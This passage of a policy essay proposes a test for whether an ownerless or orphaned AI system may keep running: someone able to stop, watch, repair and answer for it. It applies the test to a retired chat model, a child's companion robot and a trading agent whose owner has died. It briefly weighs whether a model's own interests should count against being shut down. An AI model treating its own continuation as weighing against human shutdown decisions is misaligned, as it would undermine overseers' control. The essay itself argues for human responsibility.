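- It can answer for the system, so that people who suffer harm can find it and it can pay them, if necessary through insurance.

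The party can be a person or an organisation, and several parties can divide the work if they agree who does what. All four abilities are necessary because each is of limited use alone. An insurer may be able to pay for damage but not stop it, and a hosting company may be able to shut down a machine but not know that the agent on it has no owner.

The test applies to systems that serve the public or act on other people's affairs. Stored weights need only a custodian, and supervised research needs someone to control access. An adult who runs an old model privately can judge most of the risk for herself. A system that has just lost its developer could also have a short, fixed period, such as 14 days with reduced permissions, to find a new party. A system that passes the test may continue, but no one is obliged to pay for it.

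| | Retired chat model still on its laboratory's servers | Companion robot running from a parent's computer | Trading agent whose owner has died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The laboratory can | The parent can | The host could, if it knew which machine to shut down |
| Watch | The laboratory can, within the limits of privacy law | The parent can read the logs | Anyone can see its payments on a public blockchain, but nobody has the job |
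| Repair | The laboratory can, while it has engineers who know the model | The parent can remove activities and install fixes that volunteers publish | Nobody can |
| Answer | The laboratory | The parent, within the household | Perhaps the owner's estate, if anyone tells the executor |
| Result | May continue | May continue, perhaps with fewer activities | Must stop unless someone takes charge of it |

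#### The retired chat model

GPT-4o would have passed the test throughout the months when, according to the lawsuits, it was harming people. OpenAI had the power to do all four things, but a company with that power may not use it well. The test is therefore only a minimum. If a system passes, someone still has to ask whether it does more good than harm, as they would if its developer had never left.

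The test also favours organisations with money, which is uncomfortable when the host is a careful volunteer. Suppose a laboratory closes and releases a model's weights, and a retired nurse serves it free to 2,000 people who miss it. She can switch off her server and read complaints every day, but she can't retrain the model or pay a large claim. Under the test, she would have to close the service, although she might treat its users better than a large company would. She could pass by joining with an engineer and an insurer, but if that costs $30,000 a year, each user would have to pay $15 a year.

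Under this rule, a model's own interests don't matter. If models turned out to have interests, the rule would let one stop running merely because no human volunteered to be responsible for it. Preserving the weights makes this less drastic, because people could correct the mistake later.

#### The companion robot

Parents meet the test's "repair" requirement if they can remove a faulty activity or switch the robot off. If it begins giving bad answers in open conversation, for example, they could remove the chat and keep the reading exercises. A stricter requirement would mean taking the robot away from a child whose parents can't program. That seems too harsh, because the family paid for the robot, the child is fond of it, and the risk stays mostly inside their home.

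This makes the child's safety depend on how attentive the parents are, and the child did not choose that. A parent can formally pass the test without ever reading the logs. Nobody will inspect private homes to check, and society already trusts parents with more dangerous things than a talking toy. A school with 30 such robots is responsible for other people's children, so it should meet a higher standard and have a technician who can install security fixes.

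#### The trading agent

Suppose a trading agent's owner has died, and the agent holds $50,000 and the only copy of the key. Its host and the trading venues should clearly stop serving it unless someone takes charge, because it could lose other people's money or disrupt a market with nobody there to notice.

But suppose the owner had also programmed the agent to send $300 a month to her disabled brother. If the agent stops, he loses that income, and the $50,000 stays locked in a wallet that nobody can open. He can't keep the agent running by volunteering to be the responsible party, because he can't repair it or take over its key. Applying the test would make him worse off to protect strangers from a risk that nobody has measured.

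A softer option is to let the agent keep making the payments but stop trading. The $50,000 would then last almost 14 years if it kept its value and hosting were free, and much less time if the host charged full price. This option would require a program that can pay without trading, and companies willing to serve it on those terms. If the owner didn't build that in before she died, her brother may have to lose the income.
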